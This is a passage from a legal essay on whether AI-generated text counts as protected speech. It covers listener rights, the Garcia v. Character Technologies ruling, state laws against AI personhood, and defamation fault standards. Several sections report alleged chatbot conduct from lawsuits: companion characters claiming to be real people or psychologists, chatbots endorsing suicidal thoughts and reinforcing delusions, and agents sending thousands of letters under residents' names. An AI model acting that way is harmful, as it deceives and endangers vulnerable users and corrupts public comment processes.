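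Their argument has the odd consequence that when a letter reads "I cannot afford this fee" over the name of a resident who has never heard of the letter, neither the resident nor the model has asserted anything. The letter looks like testimony, but the operator has only caused the district to believe that somebody made that claim.

As an argument against speech rights, however, it covers too little, because free speech law protects questions, novels and abstract paintings, none of which has to assert anything. It may also weaken as AI agents acquire more to lose. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence its behaviour by taking those resources away. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that blocking an agent's goals does not harm it unless it has interests, which brings the dispute back to Basl and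 Bowen's second premise.

### Speaker status for the sake of listeners

Massaro and Norton (2016) argue in *Siri-ously?* that existing free speech theory and doctrine pose "surprisingly few barriers" to protecting a machine's speech, even when no one can find an accountable human creator. Their argument does not depend on whether machines have interests. Some machines, they write, may become independent and clever enough that their speech is "theirs, not ours". They present protection as a possible but not inevitable implication of the doctrine, and suggest that people who dislike this result might rethink the doctrine.

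Massaro and Norton's claim that there are few barriers to AI speech rights is about strong AI, which *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, written with Kaminski, defines as still hypothetical machines that can actually think. The barriers are few because courts usually give reasons for protecting speech that do not depend on what the speaker is like, such as the value of the speech to those who receive it and distrust of government power to suppress it. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), a preprint, identifies these two reasons as the foundations of Massaro and Norton's position, and concludes that AI "is not yet an independent rights-bearer".

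Because the case for protecting machine speech rests so heavily on listeners, it does not establish that the machine itself has speech rights. If the air district deleted a generated letter that a resident wanted to read, she could challenge the deletion on her own behalf. Treating the machine as a speaker would add something only if no listener came forward. Massaro and Norton say that listeners' interests provide a basis for regulating the machine's speech as well as protecting it. A rule against a chatbot posing as a doctor would serve the same patients whose interests justify protecting its accurate answers.

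Others object that this approach loses sight of why free speech matters. *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?* (Bartow, 2017), a review of the later article, cites the legal scholar Edwin Baker, who held that the First Amendment's central purpose is to promote human liberty. On that view, the lack of humanness that Massaro and her co-authors find in the doctrine is a defect.

Wu (2013), in *Machine Speech*, disputes their reading of the doctrine. Wu argues that courts already let the state regulate the functional side of communication while protecting its expressive side, though they seldom state this as a rule. A telephone company, for example, does not speak through the calls it connects. Wu puts search engines and talking machines on the functional side because they are tools that help another person communicate and cannot identify with the information they handle. Wu also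 worried about how much would be protected if machine output counted as speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute quotes a warning that computers make "trillions of invisible decisions each day" and that protecting each one as speech "should give us pause".

Wu's argument works well for the 20,000 letters, because the software helps the operator oppose the fee. It works less well for a chatbot's answer about the fee, because the chatbot composes words that no person is trying to communicate, whereas a telephone carries words a caller has chosen. In that case Wu has to rely on the claim that the machine cannot identify with what it produces.

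Garvey (2022), in *Let's Get Real*, replies that human speech does not always meet this standard. Drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral judgment, Garvey observes that at least some human speech comes from unconscious emotion, without prior reflection. If the law protects an angry outburst, it cannot require that a speaker think before speaking. Garvey concludes that some existing types of AI are eligible for First Amendment protection, which goes further than Massaro and Norton.

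Brown answers that people are able to reflect even when they don't. A man who shouts an insult can regret it the next morning, or decide that he meant it. Brown doubts that AI systems can endorse or reject anything in this way.

A model can criticise and rewrite its own draft, as a defender of Garvey could point out, but it will usually write an equally fluent letter in favour of the fee if asked. A professional speechwriter will do the same, but she also has her own opinion about the fee, which she can give when she is off duty, and it is doubtful whether the model has any opinion about it.

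The legal scholar Salib argues that a model's answers are not protected speech because they have no protected speaker. In Salib's view, an answer expresses neither the user's thoughts nor the developer's, just as a child's remarks are not her parents' expression. Salib would still give generated text some weaker protection, similar to what courts apply when the state regulates loudspeakers and other things that help people speak or listen.

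### The comparison with corporations

Law has long treated some non-humans as persons. Hoel and Aguirre trace the idea to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of about 1250 gave monasteries certain rights as fictional persons but insisted that an institution without a soul was different in kind from a human being. American corporations now have speech rights, as *Citizens United* confirmed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects AI to gain some form of personhood eventually, because lawyers reason by analogy and could argue from the rights of corporations. The strength of that analogy depends on why it makes sense to treat a company as a speaker.

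Protecting a company's speech protects the ability of its shareholders and directors to speak together in pursuit of common purposes. The people behind a deployed AI agent, including the operator who set its goal and the developer who trained its model, are not its members and do not decide together what it will say. They also already have speech rights. If the state blocks the operator's letters, the operator can sue in their own name. A separate right for the software would mostly give the same person a second claim, and an operator who runs a thousand agents could acquire a thousand such claims.

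A company can also be a defendant, because it has a registered name, an address for legal papers, and assets that can pay a judgment. A typical AI agent runs in a rented account and has none of these, so this part of the analogy fails today. Legislators could change that by requiring agents to register and hold funds. AI Frontiers reports that Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein favour letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. This is consistent with Salib's position on speech, because the law can grant a right to own property without granting a right to speak.

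Finally, a company's officers can testify under oath about what the company meant by a statement and why they approved it, and their emails and minutes may confirm or contradict them. An AI agent asked why it wrote a letter will also produce an explanation, but that explanation is newly generated text that may not describe the process that produced the letter, and the agent does not risk prison for perjury. The logs are better evidence because they may preserve the operator's instructions and the agent's commands, but they are more useful for identifying a responsible human than for finding out what the agent meant.

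Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kinds of things to which anyone could grant or deny rights. This argument applies more to non-derivative rights than to legal fictions, which can attach to almost anything. A more practical objection is that speech rights for corporations have already produced doubtful claims. Brown mentions companies that invoked the First Amendment to sell records of patients' prescriptions or to avoid displaying the full price of airline tickets. A legal fiction for AI systems would create more opportunities for such claims.

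### State laws against AI personhood

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal status, declare them non-conscious, or both, and AI Frontiers counted four enacted laws by September 2026. Idaho's was the first, in 2022, and it dealt with AI only incidentally, since the debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. The law, as published in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), bars personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It expressly preserves the status Idaho already recognised for corporations and cities.

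North Dakota followed in 2023 by changing its general definition of a person through the Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*. The definition includes organisations and government bodies but excludes artificial intelligence. An earlier version, shown in a marked-up copy from the Legislative Assembly, would also have barred any new grant of personhood to corporations. Legislators abandoned that version, and the House passed the final text by 85 votes to 5, according to Plural's *HB 1361* (2023).

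Utah's law has the widest reach. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts and the Legislature itself, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026). The law defines legal personhood to cover the rights and obligations of individuals and of persons "other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, 2024), so the ban excludes both human-style rights and corporate-style status. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), from a group that seeks legal rights for animals, challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

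Tennessee enacted the most recent of the four laws in April 2026, although The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending two months later. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The original bill would also have defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of the human species, but the Senate's amendment removed both definitions, as LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) records. The Tennessee House Republicans' announcement of the bill, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), cited companies' appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

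Ohio's House Bill 469 and Missouri's HB 1746 go further and would declare AI systems non-sentient. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, defends this on religious grounds, saying that only humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it was not among the four laws AI Frontiers counted in September. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws and bills expires or requires a later review of the science.

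None of the four enacted provisions mentions speech, and their effect on free speech law is probably small. They keep state judges from developing AI personhood case by case. They cannot narrow the First Amendment, which overrides state statutes, so they would not bind a federal court in the unlikely event that it found a constitutional speech right for machines. They also do not affect whatever right a Utah resident has to read a chatbot's answers.

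### What speaker status would change in a dispute

Suppose one of the 20,000 letters falsely accuses an air board member of taking bribes, and she sues for damages. Under current law, she would sue the operator and perhaps the companies that supplied the software and the model. She may have trouble proving that any of them was at fault, but each is a legal person she can take to court.

If the law also treated the agent as a speaker, it could raise a free speech defence in its own name. The operator or the developer would most likely hire its lawyer and decide what to argue. They could then use the agent's rights to resist regulation, but deny that its words were theirs when someone sued them. If the agent became solely liable, the board member might win a judgment against a defendant with no money.

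A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the possibility of an "electronic personality" for robots that make autonomous decisions, partly so that someone would be liable for the harm they caused. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots inappropriate under any model.

Several American bills put the liability on people instead. Ohio's proposal would prohibit an AI system from bearing liability and hold its users liable, according to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed barring people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. New Jersey's A5607, which was in committee in November 2026, would classify chatbots as consumer products.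 Providers would owe damages for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. An injured user would not have to prove fault, and nobody would need to decide whether the chatbot speaks, but the bill would not help the board member, who was never a user.

AI Frontiers makes the best case for giving AI systems legal rights. An advanced agent might cause harm that no human intended or could have foreseen, leaving nobody at fault and the victim without compensation. An agent with its own assets could pay. But compulsory insurance or strict liability for the operator would also compensate the victim, and AI Frontiers accepts that existing law can probably assign liability for today's language models. None of these solutions requires the agent to have a right to speak.

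An agent could also gain much of a company's legal position without becoming a person. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring an entity, similar to a single-member limited liability company, that an AI agent would run. AI Frontiers notes that the state bans on AI personhood do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation. The board member could sue such a company but could normally collect only from its own assets. The company could invoke corporate speech rights for the letters, even though no human had decided what they should say.

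## Rights of the people who read and listen

A law that stops a chatbot from answering a question affects the person who asked it, whether or not the answer has an author. If that person has her own free speech right to receive the answer, a court can protect it without deciding whether the developer, the user or the machine was speaking. American judges call this the right to receive information. The Supreme Court developed it largely through four cases, about foreign mail, films, a visiting lecturer and the price of medicine.

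### What the state withheld, and from whom

In 1962 Congress ordered the Post Office to hold back foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, a New York pamphlet publisher, sued after officials detained a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down the law, reasoning that people would hesitate to tell the government they wanted such material. The magazine's publisher in Beijing took no part in the case. Justice William Brennan observed in a separate opinion that the senders were foreign governments with doubtful First Amendment claims. Dobson Santiago (2026) stresses in *The Listener's First Amendment* that this did not matter, because the addressees were asserting their own rights.

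In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films, which police had found in his home while searching for evidence of illegal bookmaking. The Court held that the Constitution protects "the right to receive information and ideas" and that the state may not tell a man alone at home what to watch. Obscenity falls outside the First Amendment, so the films' makers could not have claimed a right to sell them, and Stanley's right therefore did not come from theirs. However, the Court relied heavily on the privacy of the home, and two years later it refused to infer that suppliers had a right to distribute such material to willing adults. That refusal is a problem for any company that wants to rely on its customers' rights.

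Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, wanted to come to the United States to speak at universities, but the government refused him a visa. As a foreigner abroad, he had no constitutional right to enter, so the case depended on the rights of the academics who had invited him. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court agreed that the First Amendment was at stake. It was unwilling to accept that books and tapes could completely replace face-to-face questioning, which has a value of its own. The academics still lost because Congress has broad power over immigration, and the Court asked only whether the government had a legitimate and genuine reason for refusing the visa. It accepted the government's explanation that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visit.

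Consumers challenged a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising the prices of prescription drugs. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the ban, saying that a customer's interest in prices may be "as keen, if not keener by far" than her interest in urgent political debate. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and pharmacists were available to supply the information. Where a willing speaker exists, the law protects both the speaker and the recipients.

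All four cases involved human speakers. In *Lamont*, *Stanley* and *Mandel*, though, the Court recognised the listener's interest even though the speakers had no right that an American court was likely to enforce.

### Foreign governments, dead authors and chatbots

Volokh and colleagues think the listener's interest is the strongest reason to protect AI output, and they doubt that courts need to settle how far developers' own rights extend. The First Amendment refers to "speech", not speakers, and its usual purposes apply to anyone who uses speech to make up their mind.

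Volokh and colleagues argue that readers can have a right to text from a program that has no rights, just as they can have a right to a book whose author has none. They cite speakers whose own rights are weak or absent. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda in large part for the audience's sake. Courts also hold that a person's constitutional rights end at death, yet there is plainly a protected interest in reading Aristotle, Galileo or Machiavelli.

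Their test case is a state law that restricts AI output critical of the government. Suppose such a law barred chatbots from criticising air regulators, and the resident asked one whether the board had ignored evidence about the fee. If only speakers had rights, the state could answer that the developer held no opinion about furnaces, that the resident had not published anything, and that software has no rights. Officials could then block criticism of themselves, and no one would have a clear ground to object. The free speech group FIRE gives similar examples in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It asks whether, if AI output were not speech, incumbents could forbid AI-made campaign material and so protect themselves from challengers who cannot afford a staff.

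Brown reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches the same conclusion. In Sunstein's view, the state must justify any restriction on speech that people say they want to hear, even if its source has no constitutional rights. He relies on *Mandel*, which gives him only partial support, because the listeners lost. But they lost because of the government's power over immigration, and a state that censors a domestic chatbot has no comparable power.

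The legal scholar Larry Lessig questions whether the right to receive foreign propaganda extends to chatbot output. He points to *Bluman v. FEC*, in which a court upheld a ban on spending by certain foreigners in American elections, although Americans might have wanted to hear their messages. Volokh and colleagues reply that *Bluman* rests on special rules for foreigners' participation in governmental processes, while *Lamont* still protects foreign propaganda sent by mail. Their reply works for the resident who asks a chatbot a question, but it fits less well with the 20,000 letters to the air district, because an automated network that submits comments to a regulator is taking part in a governmental process.

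Another doubt draws on John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear opinions from those who believe them. Volokh and colleagues answer that this is no reason to deny protection to a devil's advocate, or to a person or program that impartially recounts what others assert. Listeners can benefit from an argument whether or not its source believes it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia* was the first prominent case in which a company used the listener theory to defend a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months messaging companion characters on Character.AI, a service that lets users create and talk to fictional personalities. His favourite imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the characters produced sexually exploitative messages and that he became anxious and depressed. She also alleged that he died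 by suicide moments after telling the Daenerys character he would "come home right now" (Brittain, Reuters, 2025).

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. She objected to the lack of age checks and to characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Psychologist". She named Google because the underlying model originated there and because Google supplied cloud services.

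The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a verdict for Garcia would violate the public's right to receive speech. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. In a reply brief, it argued that listeners have this right whatever the source of the speech, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, sees a tactical advantage in relying on listeners' rights, since the company could still deny being a publisher in a defamation case.

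On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, although a litigant normally may assert only its own. Courts make exceptions for sellers of books and similar goods because punishing the seller can cut off readers' access. She found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. The company had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech, but Conway wanted to know how the two were similar, not merely whether they were. She also drew on Justice Barrett's questions in *Moody* about decisions that people delegate to AI.

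Conway dismissed only the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let the rest of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about defects in it, such as missing age checks, and not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

Critics accused Conway of applying a test for speakers to a claim about listeners. FIRE pointed out that the defendants had raised only their users' rights, whereas her discussion of "expressive intent" concerns the person who performs the expressive act. A reader does not need to intend anything to have a right to read. Conway also wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no rights under the Bill of Rights. FIRE and Goldman both dismissed this as a reply to an argument nobody had made. Dobson Santiago compares the footnote to a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie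 the Talking Cat, in which the judges refused to hear a free speech claim on the cat's behalf and did not consider whether people had a right to listen to the cat.

The critics are right about the mismatch, but Conway did need some test. A right to receive speech applies only if there is speech to receive, and a company cannot establish that merely by showing that a customer wants its product. Dobson Santiago would ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning. This resembles the part of the *Spence* test about the audience, without the part about the speaker's intention. The messages in *Garcia* would easily have passed this test. Goldman thinks the point is too obvious to dispute, since stringing words together is what speech is, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway was wrong.

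The company could have won this argument and still lost the case, because not all speech that free speech law covers is protected. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and rejected her free speech defence. If readers' interests justify treating a chatbot's words like a person's, those words should receive no more protection than a person's would.

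Character Technologies sought permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE, CDT and EFF filed briefs in support. FIRE warned that early rulings on a new technology can become permanent rules, citing a 1997 decision on Section 230 that hundreds of courts later followed. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the order. Conway's refusal does not bind other judges, but other plaintiffs can still cite it.

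### Chatbot injury suits since *Garcia*

Most of the later suits are against OpenAI, and many of them are in California. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to handle 12 wrongful death and injury suits together, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They rely on product liability law, so they must show that the software was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm.

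Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the litigation for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There is no reported ruling in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT's users have a right to its output that OpenAI may assert. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* adds that in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another San Francisco suit, the court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused the harm.

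In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). On the listener theory, the order denied him output he may have had a right to receive. A court could justify the order by his alleged conduct, as it would an order to stay away from a victim, but it would first have to consider his interest in receiving that output.

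A family's lawsuit over a murder-suicide is also proceeding after OpenAI failed to stop it. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a Florida federal court, OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues, among other things, that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow suing over the same attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

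The number of suits grew quickly in the autumn. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these complaints and five private suits from the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, brought three of the private suits, including one concerning the death of a 15-year-old. Attorneys general can ask for changes to the service as well as damages, so their cases may test the listener theory more directly than *Garcia* did.

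### Listener rights without a human speaker

Garcia responded to the company's theory by arguing that listeners' rights derive from the rights of a human speaker, and that chatbot output consists of "probabilistic computations", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik similarly say the right to hear covers only communications that humans generate. Blackmun's remark about a willing speaker gives this view some support.

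Volokh and colleagues reply that the right to hear rests on a communication's value to its audience, which does not depend on who or what composed it. Brennan's reasoning in *Lamont* supports them against the claim that listeners' rights derive only from a speaker's rights, because the senders in that case may have had none.

The precedents for listeners' rights do not clearly extend to machine-generated speech. The staff of the *Peking Review* had no First Amendment claim in an American court, but they, like Aristotle, were people trying to persuade their readers. The cases therefore establish that the speaker need not have rights, but leave open whether there must be a speaker at all.

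Whether listeners have a right to receive chatbot output depends largely on why Blackmun mentioned a willing speaker. He may have meant that speech must begin in a human mind, which would exclude chatbots. Or he may have meant that a listener cannot force anyone to talk, in which case a willing supplier should be enough, and the company that offers a chatbot is certainly willing. The second reading fits the case better, since consumers were asking the Court to lift a ban, not to make pharmacists advertise. But Blackmun had no reason to think about text without an author, so a judge could adopt the narrower reading without contradicting him.

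### Products that emit words

A broader worry is that the listener theory would protect too much. A satnav, a talking smoke alarm and a medical device that displays a dose all give people information they want. If a user's interest in receiving words were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, manufacturers could challenge ordinary safety rules as censorship. Dobson Santiago cites *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech and struck down a state privacy law. He accepts that if every rule affecting a chatbot's output faced heightened scrutiny, Garcia would have lost.

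He would therefore cover expression that communicates ideas or information and leave out a system's functional design. Garcia's complaints about missing age checks would fall on the design side, because she was not asking the state to punish an idea. Dobson Santiago finds the same distinction in a 2022 case against Omegle, a service that randomly paired strangers for chats, including children with adults. A federal court in Oregon allowed a design claim because the alleged defect was in the pairing, which happened before anyone typed anything. That case concerned Section 230, not the First Amendment, so it is only an analogy.

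Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that a developer's design is part of its expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He prefers a 2025 Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal judge rejected claims that the online game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge considered "addictive" another way of saying the games were engaging, and thought protection should be strongest when expression has an impact.

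Goldman also argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them online. That argument became much weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The ruling concerned sexual material that is harmful to minors, so it covers some of what Garcia alleged, but not a general age-check requirement for all chatbots.

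Cases are harder when a product's design consists of words. A lawnmower without a blade guard is dangerous whatever its manual says, but if a company tunes a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate messages, the messages are the alleged defect. Dobson Santiago concedes this and would have courts ask what a rule targets. A duty to verify ages or end sessions after an hour applies whatever the chatbot produces, but a duty to prevent messages that romanticise death depends on their content, and under the listener theory a court would have to examine that duty closely. It might still survive, because the state has a strong interest in preventing suicide among children, but the state would have to show that the rule did not also stop a teenager from discussing *Romeo and Juliet* or asking for help.

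Salib proposes weaker protection for tools that help people speak or listen, which would avoid some of this difficulty. A court could apply one moderate test to both the age check and the rule on messages, without classifying either as design or content. But a moderate test is least reassuring when applied to a ban on AI criticism of officials.

### Duties to inform

Listeners' interests can also be an argument against deregulation. Brown discusses the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who holds that democratic citizens have a right to information based on two interests. Each citizen needs to be well informed to advance her own political views, and needs her fellow citizens to be well informed so that they do not support harmful or unjust policies. On one reading, the state should leave information providers alone and let them compete. But Marciel recognises that his argument may instead require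 the state to act, for instance by creating good public media or making private media present different views fairly.

A more active reading of listeners' rights could justify rules that bar chatbots from generating conspiracy theories, or that require them to answer questions on controversial topics or give contrasting answers to the same question. If a resident has a right to good information about a furnace fee, a law requiring chatbots to present both sides might seem to serve that right as well as a ban on censorship does. Volokh and colleagues begin from almost the same interests but conclude that the state should not intervene.

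American law has once accepted listeners' rights as a reason to regulate speakers. In *Red Lion* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld rules that made broadcasters cover public issues fairly and offer airtime to people they had attacked. "It is the right of the viewers and listeners", the Court wrote, "which is paramount". CDT and EFF quote the passage in support of chatbot users, but the Court wrote it to justify regulation. The Court relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies and later declined to extend that rationale to newspapers, in *Tornillo*, or to the internet, in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Anyone with enough computing power can offer a chatbot, so scarcity is a poor argument for regulating chatbots too, unless a few companies come to dominate the market so much that users have no real alternative.

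The stronger reply to Marciel's active reading is that it relies on officials to decide what counts as balance. A board that wants its fee to succeed would help decide what the other side's best argument is. In *Moody* the Supreme Court rejected a similar justification, holding that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. This reply draws on the developer's rights and on distrust of government. Listeners' interests alone cannot rule out duties to inform, so defending Volokh and colleagues' conclusion also requires one of the other arguments.

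### Listeners who are deceived, or who never chose to listen

The resident who opens a chatbot knows she is consulting a machine, but someone who believes that the "Psychologist" on the screen is a licensed human may value the advice only because of that mistake. The listener theory gives little support to this deception because it protects the listener's interest in learning things. Blackmun wrote in *Virginia Pharmacy* that states could still stop false or misleading advertising. Conway allowed Garcia's claim about deceptive trade practices to go forward, although Goldman thinks that the characters' false claims to be human or a therapist were part of the fiction, not marketing.

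Volokh and colleagues caution against extending the treatment of advertising too far to AI output. In their account, advertising gets less protection because advertisers can easily verify their claims and because the profit motive makes them hard to deter, and neither is true of most AI output. Even so, a theory based on listeners' rights favours disclosure requirements over bans. Banning a text because some readers might mistake its source also takes it from readers who would want it anyway, while requiring a disclosure lets both groups read it.

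At the air district, the deception would be more about residents' views than about machines. Officials can learn a resident's opinion from a letter she drafted with a chatbot and signed, but not from one that a person typed by hand and signed with a stranger's name. As readers, the officials have an interest in knowing whether the named resident agreed to the letter, and a label disclosing that a model wrote it would not show that.

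Some people receive speech they never chose to hear. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets, because freedom of speech and press includes the right to distribute literature and "necessarily protects the right to receive it". The Court left the decision about whether to accept callers to each household, and suggested that the city could instead punish callers who ignored a notice telling them to stay away. In 1970 the Court let householders order a mailer to stop sending them advertisements, and said that no one has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. Under these rulings the recipient decides, so a person who asks a chatbot a question can invoke the right to receive the answer, and a person whose inbox fills with generated messages can refuse them. A filter is consistent with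 her right to decide if she controls it, but not if the state imposes it and she cannot turn it off.

Much of what people see online falls between these cases. Brown observes that recommendation software lets users watch and read without searching for anything or making a deliberate choice. A user who opens an app has agreed to see something, but she has not asked for the generated video that appears next, and her scrolling is weak evidence that she wants it. Her interest in that video is real but weaker than that of someone who typed a question.

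The operator behind the 20,000 letters can claim even less support from listeners. The clerk who opens them did not ask for them, and the board members may not want them. Other residents might want to read the letters in the district's public file, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court limited who can sue as a listener to those with a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A chatbot user has such a connection if a court accepts the chatbot or its developer as the speaker. A resident who learns that the district deleted a batch of letters from no identifiable person would struggle to show that connection.

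## Legal tests that depend on what the speaker knew or intended

Even if readers have a right to receive a chatbot's answers, someone may have to pay when a false answer causes a person to lose her job. American courts usually decide who pays by examining the speaker's fault, which means what the speaker intended, knew or should have known. Intent is the hardest to prove, followed by knowledge, recklessness (ignoring a known risk) and negligence (failing to take reasonable care). Under strict liability, a defendant can lose without being at fault. The fault tests assume that somebody had the words in mind, but often nobody did when a machine generated them.

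### Room for honest mistakes

In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement supporting Martin Luther King that got several details wrong, including how many times the police had arrested him. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who oversaw the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It reasoned that people who argue about public affairs inevitably make mistakes, and that if any mistake could ruin them, they would also hold back true statements they were not sure they could prove. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. An official must therefore prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means publishing a falsehood while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

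The Court had already applied similar reasoning to people who pass on the words of others. Los Angeles made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in the shop, even if he did not know what was in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court agreed that states may ban obscenity but struck down the ordinance. It reasoned that a bookseller facing that penalty would stock only books he had inspected, so his customers would lose lawful books along with obscene ones.

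The minimum fault depends on the kind of speech.

| Kind of speech | Leading case | Fault that the state or plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to crime | *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) | Intent to produce imminent lawless action, which must also be likely |
| Defamation of a public official or public figure | *Sullivan* (1964) | Knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about it |
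| Defamation of a private person | *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) | At least negligence |
| Threats | *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) | Recklessness about whether others will take the words as a threat |
| Distribution of obscene books | *Smith v. California* (1959) | Some knowledge of the contents |

These tests can leave nobody guilty of a dangerous statement when no person chose the words. Suppose a chatbot generates a message urging a crowd to burn down the air district's office tonight. The developer did not intend a fire, and neither did the user, unless the user asked for such a message. Without that intent, neither is guilty of incitement, however likely the fire is. Someone who forwarded the message to the crowd, hoping for a fire, could be guilty.

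### One false sentence about a board member

Defamation shows the difficulty more fully. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot which members of the air board have ties to the furnace industry, and it answers that a named member took $40,000 from a manufacturer in 2023. She took nothing. To win a suit against the developer, she must show that the statement is false, that readers would take it as a factual claim about her, that it reached someone other than her, that it harmed her, and that the developer was at fault.

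Falsity is easy to prove here, and publication requires only one reader. The developer will point to the notice under the chat window that answers may contain mistakes, but most readers would take a precise sum and date as fact. Many states presume that an accusation of bribery causes harm, but since *Gertz*, plaintiffs who rely on that presumption in a matter of public concern must prove actual malice. The board member must prove actual malice anyway because she is a public official, and her chances depend on whose knowledge the court examines.

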